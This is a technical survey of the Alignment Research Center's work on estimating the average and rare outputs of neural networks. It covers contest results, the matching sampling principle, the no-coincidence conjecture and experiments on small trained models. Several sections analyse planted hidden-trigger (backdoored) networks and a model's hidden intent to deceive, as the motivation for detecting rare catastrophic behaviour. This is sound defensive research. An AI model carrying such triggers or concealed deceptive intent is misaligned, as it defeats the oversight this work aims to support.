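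Cubature still runs the network on each input. In one comparison by the contestants, a nearly complete version of this design had a squared error 2.4 times smaller than random sampling with the same number of inputs. Most of the remaining gain came from constant-factor savings in computation per run, achieved by skipping units that almost never activate and using faster matrix multiplication.

The table shows public Phase 1 scores for a few documented entries. The sampling reference comes from *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026); the analytic entry comes from *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*; and the two best entries come from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026).

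| Entry | Kind of method | Public score |
|---|---|---|
| Team Puffi, main entry | Hybrid of cubature and cumulants | 0.91 × 10^(−7) |
| kaileh57 | Cubature | 0.97 × 10^(−7) |
| skye_nygaard | Cubature | 1.55 × 10^(−7) |
| Reference | Plain sampling | 6.5 × 10^(−7) |
| Team Puffi, second entry | Analytic | 16.5 × 10^(−7) |

Team Puffi's main entry uses an analytic method for the first nine layers, where it is still accurate, and cubature for the whole network. It then uses the difference between the two at layer nine as a control variate to correct the final estimate. In the team's tests, this reduced the squared error by 17.6%. The best use of cumulants on these deep networks was therefore to improve a sampling-like method rather than replace it.

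The documented entries may not include the winner. A few contestants with better public scores published nothing, and the organisers removed two suspiciously low scores from the top of the leaderboard. Prizes also depend on a separate evaluation on networks the contestants have not seen.

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to help methods based on cumulants. *Everything we tried*, by the contestant 504aldo, reports a factorized K = 3 entry in about tenth place, with a squared error of 2.1 × 10^(−8) at a quarter of the budget. The infinite-width formula for ReLU correlations gives an output variance of about 0.07 for these networks. Plain sampling with the same computation would then have a squared error of about 4 × 10^(−6), roughly 200 times as large. This suggests that cumulant propagation can beat plain sampling by a wide margin even at 16 layers if the network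 is wide enough.

Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. According to one contestant's post, the winners were to be announced on 15 November, but as of early December there is no known official list of winners or final scores for either phase. The prizes for best algorithmic contribution and best score may go to different methods, because Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic estimators over methods that rely heavily on sampling.

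## Can a short explanation supplied with the weights close the gap?

ARC's matching sampling principle covers every network, including those whose weights have structure. The estimator receives a short string, called an explanation, that describes this structure. Two of the principle's three conditions are precisely defined, and known methods can nearly always satisfy both. The principle therefore depends on the third condition, that the estimator be mechanistic, and nobody has formally defined "mechanistic".

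### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center states the principle for networks with two inputs, a context c and an ordinary input x, both uniformly random bit strings. For weights θ and context c, let μ(c) and σ²(c) be the mean and variance of the output over x. The estimator receives θ, c, an error tolerance ε and an explanation π, and must estimate μ(c).

According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator, and every choice of θ has an explanation of at most O(|θ|) bits, such that for every ε above zero:

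- The estimator takes at most on the order of 1/ε² times as long as one run of the network.
- Its error satisfies E[(estimate − μ(c))²] ≤ ε²·E[σ²(c)], where both averages are over random contexts.
- The estimator is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe the time and accuracy of sampling with 1/ε² runs. The explanation may depend on θ but not on c or ε.

The first version of ARC's principle was trivial because it had no context. If a 0/1-valued network has 100 input bits, 101 bits are enough to write down its exact acceptance probability, so the explanation could include that number and the estimator could copy it. With a 100-bit context there are 2^100 averages, far too many to list in an explanation of a few million bits.

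The principle requires accuracy only on average over contexts c, because some networks treat c as a program and run it on x. The explanation can't depend on c, so an estimator that had to be accurate for every c would have to analyse even the worst possible program without help from the explanation. If θ is empty and c contains the weights of an MLP, the principle becomes the average-case problem that Wu and colleagues studied.

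To illustrate what an explanation should contain, ARC describes a circuit whose average output is 0.49. A calculation that treats the gates as independent gives 0.50. The error could arise because several gates share an input. For example, the same calculation gives 1/16 for (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), but the true average is 1/8. An explanation can correct this error by including the fact that x₂ appears twice.

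Another possible cause is that the output depends on only 10 of the 100 input bits and happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 settings. There is no reason for the 49%. The explanation says only that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator tries the settings itself. If it has time for only N of them, it counts each of the others as 1/2. When the outputs behave like fair coin tosses, its mean squared error is

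(1,024 − N)/(4 · 1,024²).

For N = 512 this is 0.00012, compared with 0.00049 for 512 random samples. This fourfold reduction is the smallest for any N, so the explanation always helps here, but over much of the range only by a modest constant factor. ARC expects many networks to contain unexplainable randomness of this kind, which is why the principle is only that sampling can be matched.

A method that matched plain sampling on every architecture would also match more sophisticated samplers. An importance sampler, for example, can be treated as a network that takes the sampler's random bits as input and outputs its estimate. Applying the principle to that network with ε = 1 gives an estimator that is as accurate as the sampler and takes about as long.

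### What the word "mechanistic" adds

Suppose a simple calculation predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on the first 100 inputs that an estimator tries. Sampling would return an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2^n, where 2^n is the number of possible inputs, because it doesn't assume without a reason that the other inputs behave the same way. If the network does always output 1, the explanation has to supply that reason.

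The same rule applies inside the network, so ARC would not let an estimator infer from 100 samples that two units are correlated, even if the estimator drew those samples from its own model of an earlier layer. An estimator may use random bits to choose which inputs to examine, as long as it draws no conclusion about the inputs it did not examine.

Without this condition, the principle is easy to satisfy. An estimator with random bits can sample. A deterministic estimator can use the method from Goldreich's survey that runs the network on r + a₁s, r + a₂s and so on. For any fixed context c, the squared error of N such runs averages σ²(c)/N over random choices of r and s. Averaging over contexts as well gives the mean of σ²(c)/N, so at least one fixed pair (r, s) has an average squared error across contexts no larger than this, and the explanation can consist of that pair.

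To cover every ε, the explanation can list one pair for each power of two up to the number of inputs. For a network with 256 input bits, the list takes about 132,000 bits, while the weights of the 256-unit MLP take 5.2 million. This argument needs no unproved assumption, and it works whenever the number of bits in the weights is at least roughly the square of the input length. But the explanation is only a sampler seed that happens to work well for this network, and it does not describe the network's structure.

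Under a hardness assumption, an estimator may not even need the seed. *Derandomization that is rarely wrong from short advice that is typically good* (Goldreich and Wigderson, 2002) takes the random bits from the problem's own input. It starts with an algorithm that needs a short advice string, where at least two thirds of the possible strings each work for every input. It then uses an extractor, a function that combines an imperfect source of randomness with a few truly random bits to produce nearly uniform bits. The input serves as the imperfect source. The method tries every setting of the truly random bits, runs the algorithm once with each resulting advice string, and takes the majority answer.

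This can fail on only a few inputs, at most 2^k, where k is only slightly larger than the length of the advice. If it failed on more, an input chosen at random from them would contain enough randomness for the extractor to work, and most of the resulting advice strings would be good, which contradicts the failure.

The advice needs to be much shorter than the input, but Adleman's argument gives advice that is longer. Goldreich and Wigderson shorten it with a pseudorandom generator. They assume that, for every polynomial size bound, some problem in P is hard to approximate for circuits of that size, even if the circuits have gates that solve satisfiability. For any δ > 0, every problem in BPP then has a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that errs on at most 2^(n^δ) of the 2^n inputs of length n. With n = 10,000 and δ = 1/2, that is at most 2^100 errors among 2^10,000 inputs.

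Kinne, van Melkebeek and Shaltiel (2010), in *Pseudorandom Generators, Typically-Correct Derandomization, and Circuit Lower Bounds*, develop a related approach that uses the input as the seed of a generator. The generator's output has to include its seed, because the algorithm it must fool receives the input as well as the random bits.

These methods nearly meet the principle's first two conditions without using an explanation. They fall short because trying every setting of the extra bits multiplies the running time by a polynomial factor, and because a few wrong contexts matter when the allowed error is extremely small.

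No theorem can refute the principle until "mechanistic" is defined. A refutation would need a definition that excludes lucky seeds and a family of networks on which every mechanistic estimator does worse than sampling, whatever short explanation it receives. The counterexample to ARC's conjecture about cumulative squared error shows that a precise statement in this area can be refuted quickly.

### A hidden trigger as the context

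A hidden-trigger network outputs 1 when a pseudorandom generator G turns its k-bit input x into a particular string of 2k bits. Let the context c be that string, so that M(c, x) = 1 exactly when G(x) = c. Suppose for simplicity that G never gives the same output for two inputs. A fraction 2^(−k) of contexts then have a trigger, and for each of these

μ(c) = 2^(−k) and σ²(c) = 2^(−k)(1 − 2^(−k)).

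For all other contexts, both are zero.

Consider an estimator that always returns zero. Its squared error, averaged over contexts, is 2^(−k)·2^(−2k) = 2^(−3k). The principle allows

ε²·2^(−2k)·(1 − 2^(−k)),

so returning zero is accurate enough as long as 1/ε² is at most 2^k − 1. Beyond that point the estimator has time to try all 2^k inputs. The principle's conditions on time and error therefore hold for every ε, without any explanation. For k = 128 and a budget of 10,000 runs, the error of answering zero is about 3 × 10^34 times smaller than the principle allows.

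Yet this estimator gives the same answer whether or not c has a trigger, until it has enough time for exhaustive search. Making triggers common would not change this, because answering zero does as well as sampling on any rare event of probability p until sampling has used about 1/p runs.

An estimator can therefore always match sampling without detecting any event that sampling would miss, but ARC's catastrophe detector has to detect such events. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on structured ones. The principle doesn't imply this conjecture.

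### Explanations written during training

The principle only requires that a good explanation exist, but a developer also has to find it. ARC's "train and explain" version therefore requires that, for every training algorithm T that turns a string of random bits into weights, there is an explainer E that receives the same bits, takes at most a constant factor longer than T, and produces an explanation. The error condition averages over T's random bits as well as over contexts. The original principle is the special case in which T and E have unlimited time.

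This version handles planted triggers well. Suppose T picks a random s and builds the hidden-trigger network for y = G(s). The explainer has access to s and can copy its k bits into the explanation. The estimator runs the network once on s, gets 1, and returns 2^(−k). If T had picked y directly at random, the explainer could report that choice instead, and the estimator would return about 2^(−2k), the average over all possible y. If G is secure, no fast algorithm could tell the two networks apart without the explanation.

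An explanation can be useful even when nobody knows the trigger. ARC mentions a model that behaves catastrophically when given the factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two secret primes. If the input is a pair of 1,024-bit numbers, exactly two of the 2^2048 possible inputs are triggers, one for each order of the primes. An explanation can include the fact that RSA-2048 has two prime factors of this size, which gives the right probability without revealing either trigger.

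For more complicated structure, ARC has only a rough idea of what an explanation should look like. One proposal uses compression. The first step is to find an estimator that works whenever no much shorter program can quickly generate the weights θ. If such a program exists, it is the explanation, and the estimator analyses it instead of θ. The hope is that any structure that misleads an estimator also makes the weights compressible.

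A short explanation of a network can take a long time to use. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed completely describe the weights of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human examples. This description takes very few bits, but recovering the weights from it requires repeating the whole training run. A researcher at ARC suggests that a good explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. The researcher also writes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

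The train-and-explain version would fail if a training algorithm could build structure into a network without ever representing it in a usable form, so that an explainer with similar computing time couldn't extract it. Gradient descent might be such an algorithm, because it adjusts weights without recording why the adjustments work. Simple planted triggers are not counterexamples, because whoever plants a trigger has to represent it at some point.

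### What checking an explanation costs

In both versions, the estimator uses the explanation without checking it. The Alignment Research Center concludes that if the explanation had to be verifiable by the estimator, the estimator would take |θ| times as long.

The extra time is for networks that an adversary chose because their average output is, by chance, unusually far from its expected value. Suppose that each θ gives an independent random function from n bits to one bit. For a typical θ, the mean squared difference between the average output and 1/2 is 1/(4·2^n). An adversary who picks the most extreme of the 2^|θ| functions can make the squared difference about 1.4|θ| times larger. An explanation can include the claim that this happened, but no short proof of it.

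An estimator that ignores the claim and returns 1/2 still matches the accuracy of N samples if N is below about 2^n/(1.4|θ|). Above that, the safest option is to run the network on all 2^n inputs, which takes up to 1.4|θ| times as many runs as sampling. For the 256-unit MLP, |θ| is 5.2 million, and ARC does not expect such a large factor to be practical.

Complexity theorists have studied much longer explanations that can be verified. Williams (2016) proved in *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* that a randomized algorithm can check a proof of the exact number of satisfying assignments of a formula with n variables in about 2^(n/2) steps. The proof is the polynomial described earlier in connection with Chen and Tell's lower bound. This is a Merlin-Arthur proof, in which Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, sends a single message and Arthur checks it using random bits.

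The theorem also covers circuits whose depth grows more slowly than n. These include threshold networks with a fixed number of layers, because a small circuit of logarithmic depth can replace each threshold gate. For n = 100, checking the proof takes about 10^15 steps, up to polynomial factors, and confirms the exact acceptance probability. Sampling with 10^15 runs would leave a typical error of about 1.5 × 10^(−8) when p is near one half. Checking a proof can therefore be faster than sampling when very high accuracy is needed, even in the worst case. The worst-case limits based on SETH do not apply to an estimator that receives such a proof.

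But the proof is also about 2^(n/2) bits long, while ARC's explanations have to be about as short as the weights. Williams notes that a proof limited to 2^ℓ bits takes about 2^(n−ℓ) steps to check. With n = 100 and a proof of 5.2 million bits, that is about 2 × 10^23 steps, so a short proof reduces the number of steps only by a factor of about its own length. Producing the long proof is no easier than counting, since the obvious way to compute the polynomial takes about 2^n steps.

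Exchanging several messages would take far fewer bits than sending a single one. If Merlin and Arthur exchange c rounds of messages, the time and the length both fall to about 2^(n/(c+1)). For n = 100 and nine rounds, that is 2^10, times a polynomial factor. But Merlin's later messages depend on Arthur's random choices, so they can't be written in advance as an explanation.

These proofs refuted a version of the strong exponential time hypothesis for Merlin-Arthur proofs. OpenAI's counting algorithm has since made them unnecessary for k-SAT, but for general formulas, checking them is still much faster than running any known algorithm.

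### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's belief in short explanations comes from a more general idea, proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

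The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate has a different output for each input, so that the whole circuit permutes its possible inputs. Let C be such a circuit on 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros leads to an output that ends in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads C and an advice string π, such that:

- For every circuit with property P, V accepts some π of polynomial length.
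- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no π at all.

For n = 20, about 10^12 inputs end in 20 zeros. If C were a random permutation, each would lead to an output ending in 20 zeros with probability 2^(−20), so about a million of them would do so. The probability that none does is roughly

e^(−2^n) = e^(−1,048,576) ≈ 10^(−455,000).

ARC suggests sampling circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate is a random permutation of the eight settings of three bits. For n = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits, so we would not expect even one of them to have property P by chance. Some circuits do have P, such as the one that flips every bit, but in that case the reason is obvious from the circuit's structure. The conjecture says that whenever a circuit has P, there is a reason that fits in a short string.

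The verifier V can accept some circuits that don't have property P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. The expected number of violating inputs is then 1 for each setting of the first n bits, and all the settings behave identically, so P holds with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V may have to accept every circuit of this form because it can't distinguish those that have P from those that don't. This is allowed because such circuits are a tiny fraction of random circuits.

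### The 99% clause and NP = coNP

If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Most theorists doubt that NP = coNP, which would mean, for example, that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable.

The equivalence follows from a simple reduction. Let D be any circuit with n inputs and one output, and define a reversible circuit on three n-bit strings x, y and z. This circuit leaves the strings unchanged if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. An input with z = 0…0 gives an output ending in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P if and only if D never outputs 1. A verifier that was always right about P could therefore confirm that any unsatisfiable circuit is unsatisfiable.

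The 99% clause makes the task much easier, because V only needs to detect some feature that random circuits rarely have. Compressibility is one candidate. Suppose specifying a random circuit takes L bits, and let V accept π if it is a program of at most L − 8 bits that quickly prints C. There are fewer than 2^(L−7) such programs, so V accepts fewer than 0.8% of random circuits. The conjecture would follow if every circuit with property P had a description this short that could be decompressed quickly. No existing theorem guarantees one, since a circuit's shortest description may take exponential time to decompress.

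ARC arrived at reversible circuits after two simpler versions failed. The first concerned ordinary circuits with one output bit that always output 1. A verifier could satisfy that version without any advice by running the circuit on a few inputs and accepting if every output was 1. Many random circuits also compute constant functions, so the property isn't surprising. The second version concerned circuits from 2n bits to n bits that never output all zeros. Testing a few inputs no longer works, because a violation may be too rare to find, but this version failed because random circuits still don't behave like random functions.

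The choice of gates matters for reversible circuits too. A Toffoli gate flips one bit when two others are both 1. Circuits made only of Toffoli gates map the all-zero input to itself, so none of them has property P, and a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy the conjecture. Random gates on three bits avoid this problem.

### Objections and possible refutations

In ARC's view, an explanation need not be a proof, so every circuit with property P could have a short explanation even though some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) compares a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, with a heuristic estimator, which always gives a best estimate and revises it when it receives a new argument.

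Christiano, Neyman and Xu give the example of twin primes, pairs of primes x and x + 2. If the two were prime independently, there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N. The same assumption gives the same estimate for pairs x and x + 1, which is badly wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. That observation is a short argument that corrects the estimate. They list six properties that a good heuristic estimator should have, and know of no estimator with all six. They also expect that a valid argument will sometimes make an estimate worse, so an estimator that relies on its explanation could become less accurate even when every statement in the explanation is true.

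Another objection is that the conjecture may be much stronger than it looks. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows how to raise the 99% under an extra assumption. Let A be the set of circuits that V accepts although they lack property P. An accepted π and an input that violates P together give a short proof that a circuit is in A. Recognising circuits without property P is NP-complete, so a fast procedure f can turn any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks property P exactly when C is in A. The new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C). It still accepts every circuit with property P but may reject some members of A.

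The extra assumption is that each such step removes at least a fixed fraction δ of the wrongly accepted circuits. After m steps, the verifier still wrongly accepts at most 0.01·(1 − δ)^m of the circuits without property P. With δ = 0.1, reducing this share from 1% to 0.001% takes 66 steps. But the exponent in the verifier's running time can grow by a constant factor at each step. If it doubles each time, 66 steps multiply it by 7 × 10^19. The amplified statement is therefore much weaker than NP = coNP. ARC researchers also replied that they did not see why the extra assumption should be true.

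*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* leans towards the conjecture being false, but explains why a refutation would be hard. If NP = coNP, a verifier can check property P exactly, and the conjecture is true. Refuting it would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. Proving the conjecture may be impossible. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could exclude a circuit that has property P purely by chance.

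A refutation based on a plausible hardness assumption is more realistic, but the usual cryptographic method, generating circuits that have property P and look random, would not work. For any fast generator of such circuits, a verifier can accept exactly the circuits it produces, using the generator's random bits as π. These circuits all have property P, so accepting them causes no errors. A refutation therefore has to show that unexplained circuits exist without giving a fast way to generate them.

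### A version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version for random tanh networks of width n, with depth proportional to log n and no biases. The inputs are the 2^n vectors with entries 1 and −1, and the rare property is that no input makes all n outputs negative. The verifier must accept some advice string for every network with this property, and none for 99% of random networks. They take no position on whether this version is true.

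As stated, the property does not seem rare. For a fixed input, the random weights in the last layer make each output negative with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so all n are negative with probability 2^(−n). With 2^n inputs, a random network has on average exactly one input whose outputs are all negative. If different inputs behave almost independently, as Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem suggests, about 37% of random networks have no such input. The verifier would have to accept all of these and reject 99% of random networks, which is impossible.

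The conjecture is easy to repair by restricting the property to the first n/2 outputs. A random network then has 2^(n/2) violating inputs on average, and by the independence calculation the chance of having none is about e^(−2^(n/2)). The theorem is too weak at this depth to confirm that figure, and the true probability could be much larger.

Dunbar and Aaronson write that if ARC's conjecture is true and an accurate verifier exists, this would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If the conjecture is false, they would expect AI models to contain inscrutable circuits. The second inference is weaker, because a few exceptions for each verifier would be enough to refute the conjecture, and those circuits could be so unusual that training never produces one.

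## What is the evidence on trained networks?

ARC's deductive estimates of a trained network's average output have beaten sampling only on a model with ten weights. Several methods have beaten plain sampling for rare outputs of small language models, but the best of them still run the network. Theorems about random networks or networks chosen by an adversary don't settle how much more such methods can improve, because trained networks are neither.

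### Rare outputs of small language models

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton released the first experiments on this problem in 2024. (Gabriel Wu is not the Wu of Wu and colleagues.) They used transformers, the kind of network behind language models, with one, two and four layers, and random prompts drawn from precisely specified distributions. They tried to estimate how often a network's top choice for the next token, or word fragment, would be one particular token.

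The true probabilities ranged from about one in a billion to one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion runs but allowed each method only 65,536. In that many runs, plain sampling misses an event of probability one in 100,000 about half the time and almost always misses one of probability one in a billion.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. They chose prompts using the network's gradients, which show what changes to a prompt would raise the target token's score.

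The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which records the network's internal values on ordinary prompts and extrapolates to values that never occurred. One method splits each recorded vector of internal values into its component along a chosen direction and the remainder. It assumes the two parts are independent and pairs every component with every remainder, so 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion combinations.

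Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. Activation extrapolation is closer to what ARC wants, because it can assign a probability to an event without finding an example of it. Importance sampling has to find prompts that produce the target, so it would fail on a network with a cryptographically hidden trigger.

In 2026 Wu and colleagues reported much better results on rare events with a method that shares features with activation extrapolation. But they tested it on random networks, and no similar result is known for trained language models.

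### Estimating layer by layer

Gabriel Wu's undergraduate thesis studied deduction-projection estimators. As the Alignment Research Center defines them, these estimators model each layer in turn with the best-fitting member of a chosen family of distributions. The deduction step calculates how a layer changes the current distribution, and the projection step replaces the result with a member of the family. Cumulant propagation is one such estimator.

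An example shows how projection causes errors. Suppose a standard Gaussian value passes through one ReLU and then through another. The second ReLU changes nothing, so the average stays at 0.399. An estimator that uses only Gaussians replaces the first ReLU's output with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. That Gaussian is negative about 25% of the time, and the second ReLU turns those negative values into zeros. This raises the estimate to 0.485, 21% too high.

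These errors are small in wide random networks, but training can produce units that depend mainly on one or two earlier units, and the errors for those units can remain large.

### Proofs of accuracy

A proof that a network is accurate on at least a certain fraction of inputs is a stricter form of explanation. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues measured how the length of such proofs affects the bounds they give. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer, to find the largest number in a short list, and compared 102 computer-assisted proof strategies.

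With 64 possible numbers and lists of length four, there are 16.8 million inputs. The longest proof runs the network on all of them and gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the network's structure to cover only lists with at most three different numbers, about 262,000 combinations. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but the bounds were tighter when the proof relied on a more faithful account of how the network worked.

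The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, the small parts of the weights that follow no apparent pattern. A proof has to cover the worst case, in which these errors all add up in the same harmful direction. For example, 100 errors of size 0.01 could add up to 1, but if their signs are random, their sum is typically about 0.1. An estimator can treat the signs as random, so it could be accurate where a short proof is not, but it would not guarantee that the signs are random.

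### Three tiny trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent ReLU networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. A recurrent network reads one number at a time and uses the same weights at each step to update a few hidden values. ARC aims to estimate the network's accuracy on Gaussian inputs by deduction.

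| Hidden units | List length | Weights | Accuracy | Deduction compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Much cheaper |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly equal |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate |

For a list of two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller. The identity

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

makes it possible to build a perfect network by hand, with outputs x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁. The trained network comes close to this. Near the line x₀ = x₁, the difference between its outputs is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2^11. It therefore makes mistakes only in two thin wedges beside the line, which cover a fraction of about

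1/(2π · 2^11) ≈ 1/13,000

of the plane. This calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach the same accuracy.

ARC also checks whether an explanation is complete by measuring, in bits, how surprising the facts it uses are. For the smallest network, the signs and sizes of weights account for 14 bits, comparisons between coefficients for 4, and the two near-equalities for 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about the amount of selection that training applied, so ARC considers this network fully understood.

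The analysis checks each region where the network is linear, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work enough to roughly match sampling.

In the 432-weight network, ARC worked out approximately what five of the 16 hidden units do. Several of them compute the largest number so far, leaving out one position, which helps to identify the second-largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network with 22 hidden units that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 units have many strong connections, and the approximation errors grow as ARC analyzes more complex units.

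The standard ARC has to meet is modest in absolute terms. One run of this network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million and give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC writes that matching sampling on most of its larger models would be a major research breakthrough. The method would also have to work on average over retrained or slightly altered versions of the network, because a single estimate can be right by luck.

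Later reports show little change. Hilton (2026) still described the target as surprisingly difficult in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on 31 August. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, wrote in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* (2026) that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone".

A reader claimed that a program had computed the 432-weight network's accuracy exactly from its weights, getting 0.953019. A Monte Carlo estimate gave the same six digits. An independent Monte Carlo estimate would be expected to match that closely only with more than 100 billion runs, so the calculation may have relied on the same samples. The code is private, so the claim cannot be checked.

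### Training on an estimate

An estimator that computes the expected loss from the weights can also guide training. Cumulant propagation gives an estimate that varies smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can lower it without drawing any inputs. Wu and colleagues tried this on distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher was a random network with four hidden layers of width 16, and the student had four hidden layers of width 8.

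The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary gradient descent on samples, which used a similar amount of computation per step. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because their method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as soon as it learns. The networks were also very narrow. The conjectured error of cumulant propagation depends on depth divided by width, which is 1/2 for the student and only 1/64 for the 256-unit networks on which the method beat sampling. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can work, but provides little evidence about how efficient it would be on wide networks.

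### A trained second layer

ARC's most developed theory for trained networks covers networks with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer of weights is random, and gradient descent trains the second layer, v, to match a target function. The output passes through a final nonlinear function, so the closed formula for one hidden layer does not apply.

The difficulty is that training can make the high-order cumulants large. Suppose the value before the final function is

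f(x) = xᵀAx − tr A,

where x is Gaussian and A is a symmetric matrix that depends on the weights. The k-th cumulant of f, for k of at least 2, is

2^(k−1) · (k − 1)! · tr(A^k).

When f is scaled to have variance 1, its third cumulant is 0.28 if A acts equally on 100 directions, and f is close to Gaussian. If A acts on only one direction, the third cumulant is 2.8 and the fourth is 12. Training may well produce a matrix that acts on only one direction, so an estimator cannot safely ignore the higher-order cumulants.

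ARC's solution is to include the coefficients of f, such as the entries of A, in the explanation. For n inputs, the coefficients of degree d form an array with n^d entries. With 100 inputs and a million hidden units, the degree-three array has as many entries as v, so it fits in an explanation about as long as the weights. The coefficients depend linearly on v, so it should be possible to update them as v changes during training.

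The last step is computing the cumulants from these arrays. In general, each cumulant is an infinite sum of terms like tr(A^k), which are products of several arrays summed over shared indices. Brute force is fast enough when the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input. For narrower hidden layers, the Alignment Research Center was still looking in 2025 for a way to identify and skip the negligible terms. There is no known report of a full solution since then, and Wu and colleagues listed learned MLPs as a key challenge in May 2026.

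### Splitting the weights into structure and randomness

For deeper networks, ARC hopes to start from its method for random weights and correct it as training proceeds. Wu and colleagues propose treating the weights as the sum of a structured part, which training selected to lower the loss, and a random part. The estimator would track the structured part explicitly and use cumulants for the random part.

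For example, suppose we add 5uvᵀ to a random 256 × 256 weight matrix of the kind Wu and colleagues use, where u and v are vectors of length 1 with entries of 1/16 or −1/16. Each weight changes by only 0.02, about a fifth of its typical size. Yet the new matrix stretches v by a factor of about 5, while the random matrix alone stretches a typical vector by 1.4 and no vector by much more than 2.8. An estimator that treated all the weights as random could badly underestimate the effect of inputs along v. An explanation containing only u, v and the number 5 would be enough to correct the estimate.

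Real training changes every layer at once, and nobody has shown how to find such a decomposition in general. The Alignment Research Center suggests updating the explanation a little after each gradient step. The explanation would then describe a structured distribution, and the current weights would look like a random draw from it.

ARC does not think this works exactly as stated. A network could apply a one-way function to its own weights and base the rest of its computation on the result. The useful explanation might then be a short description of that result, which a description of the weights would not reveal.

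Some contestants in the White-Box Estimation Challenge asked for a round on trained networks. ARC replied that such a contest would be hard to design, because contestants could train many similar networks beforehand and fit a program that predicts their average outputs. That program would be hard to beat by analysing the weights.

### Inputs known only through examples

All of these methods assume a precisely specified input distribution, such as a Gaussian. A language model's inputs come from people and websites, and developers have only examples of them. Even a perfect analysis of the weights would not show how the inputs are distributed beyond those examples.

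Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when a prompt has three unusual properties, and each property appears twice in 10,000 example prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is about 8 × 10^(−12). If they tend to occur together, it could be far higher. If none of the 10,000 prompts has all three, we can rule out only probabilities above about 3 × 10^(−4), at 95% confidence. That upper limit is almost 40 million times the estimate that assumes independence, and the weights may contain no information about which is closer to the truth.

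A partial solution is to estimate a few statistics from the examples and propagate them through the network. According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues did this in 2022 for small networks that classify handwritten digits. They measured cumulants of the images for each digit and trained the networks on the resulting estimates. But they focused on means and covariances, which contain little information about rare combinations of properties.

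Another option is to train a second network that turns Gaussian noise into realistic inputs. The combined system then has a precisely defined input distribution, but the difficulty moves to the second network, which learned from real data and which an estimator also has to account for.

Board games avoid the problem of unknown inputs, because the rules specify everything. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their conjecture is bold, since it implies that an estimator could predict how often one chess program beats another without having them play. Christiano expects explaining a chess program to be about as hard as explaining a language model, apart from the language model's unknown inputs.

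### Can anyone find the explanations?

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left because he doubted the whole approach, and he set out his doubts in 2025. One of them was about how an automatic search would select what to explain. A model may have learned both that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, without learning any theory that connects them. A search that favors deeper explanations might use up its compute rediscovering the theory of gravity and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety.

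A supporter of ARC's approach replied that ordinary training faces a similar problem. Gradient descent determines which facts a network memorises and which it derives from general rules, simply by lowering the loss. The weakness of this analogy is that a model's hidden intention to deceive may not affect its training loss, so lowering that loss would not lead a search to explain it.

ARC has since changed its plan. It said in a 2026 reply that the search no longer needs to rank facts by importance, but should capture all the structure the model learned and leave the rest to the estimator. For a very specific question, the explanation may also need extra bits, about as many as it takes to state the question. The new plan answers the objection about priorities but requires a more ambitious explanation.

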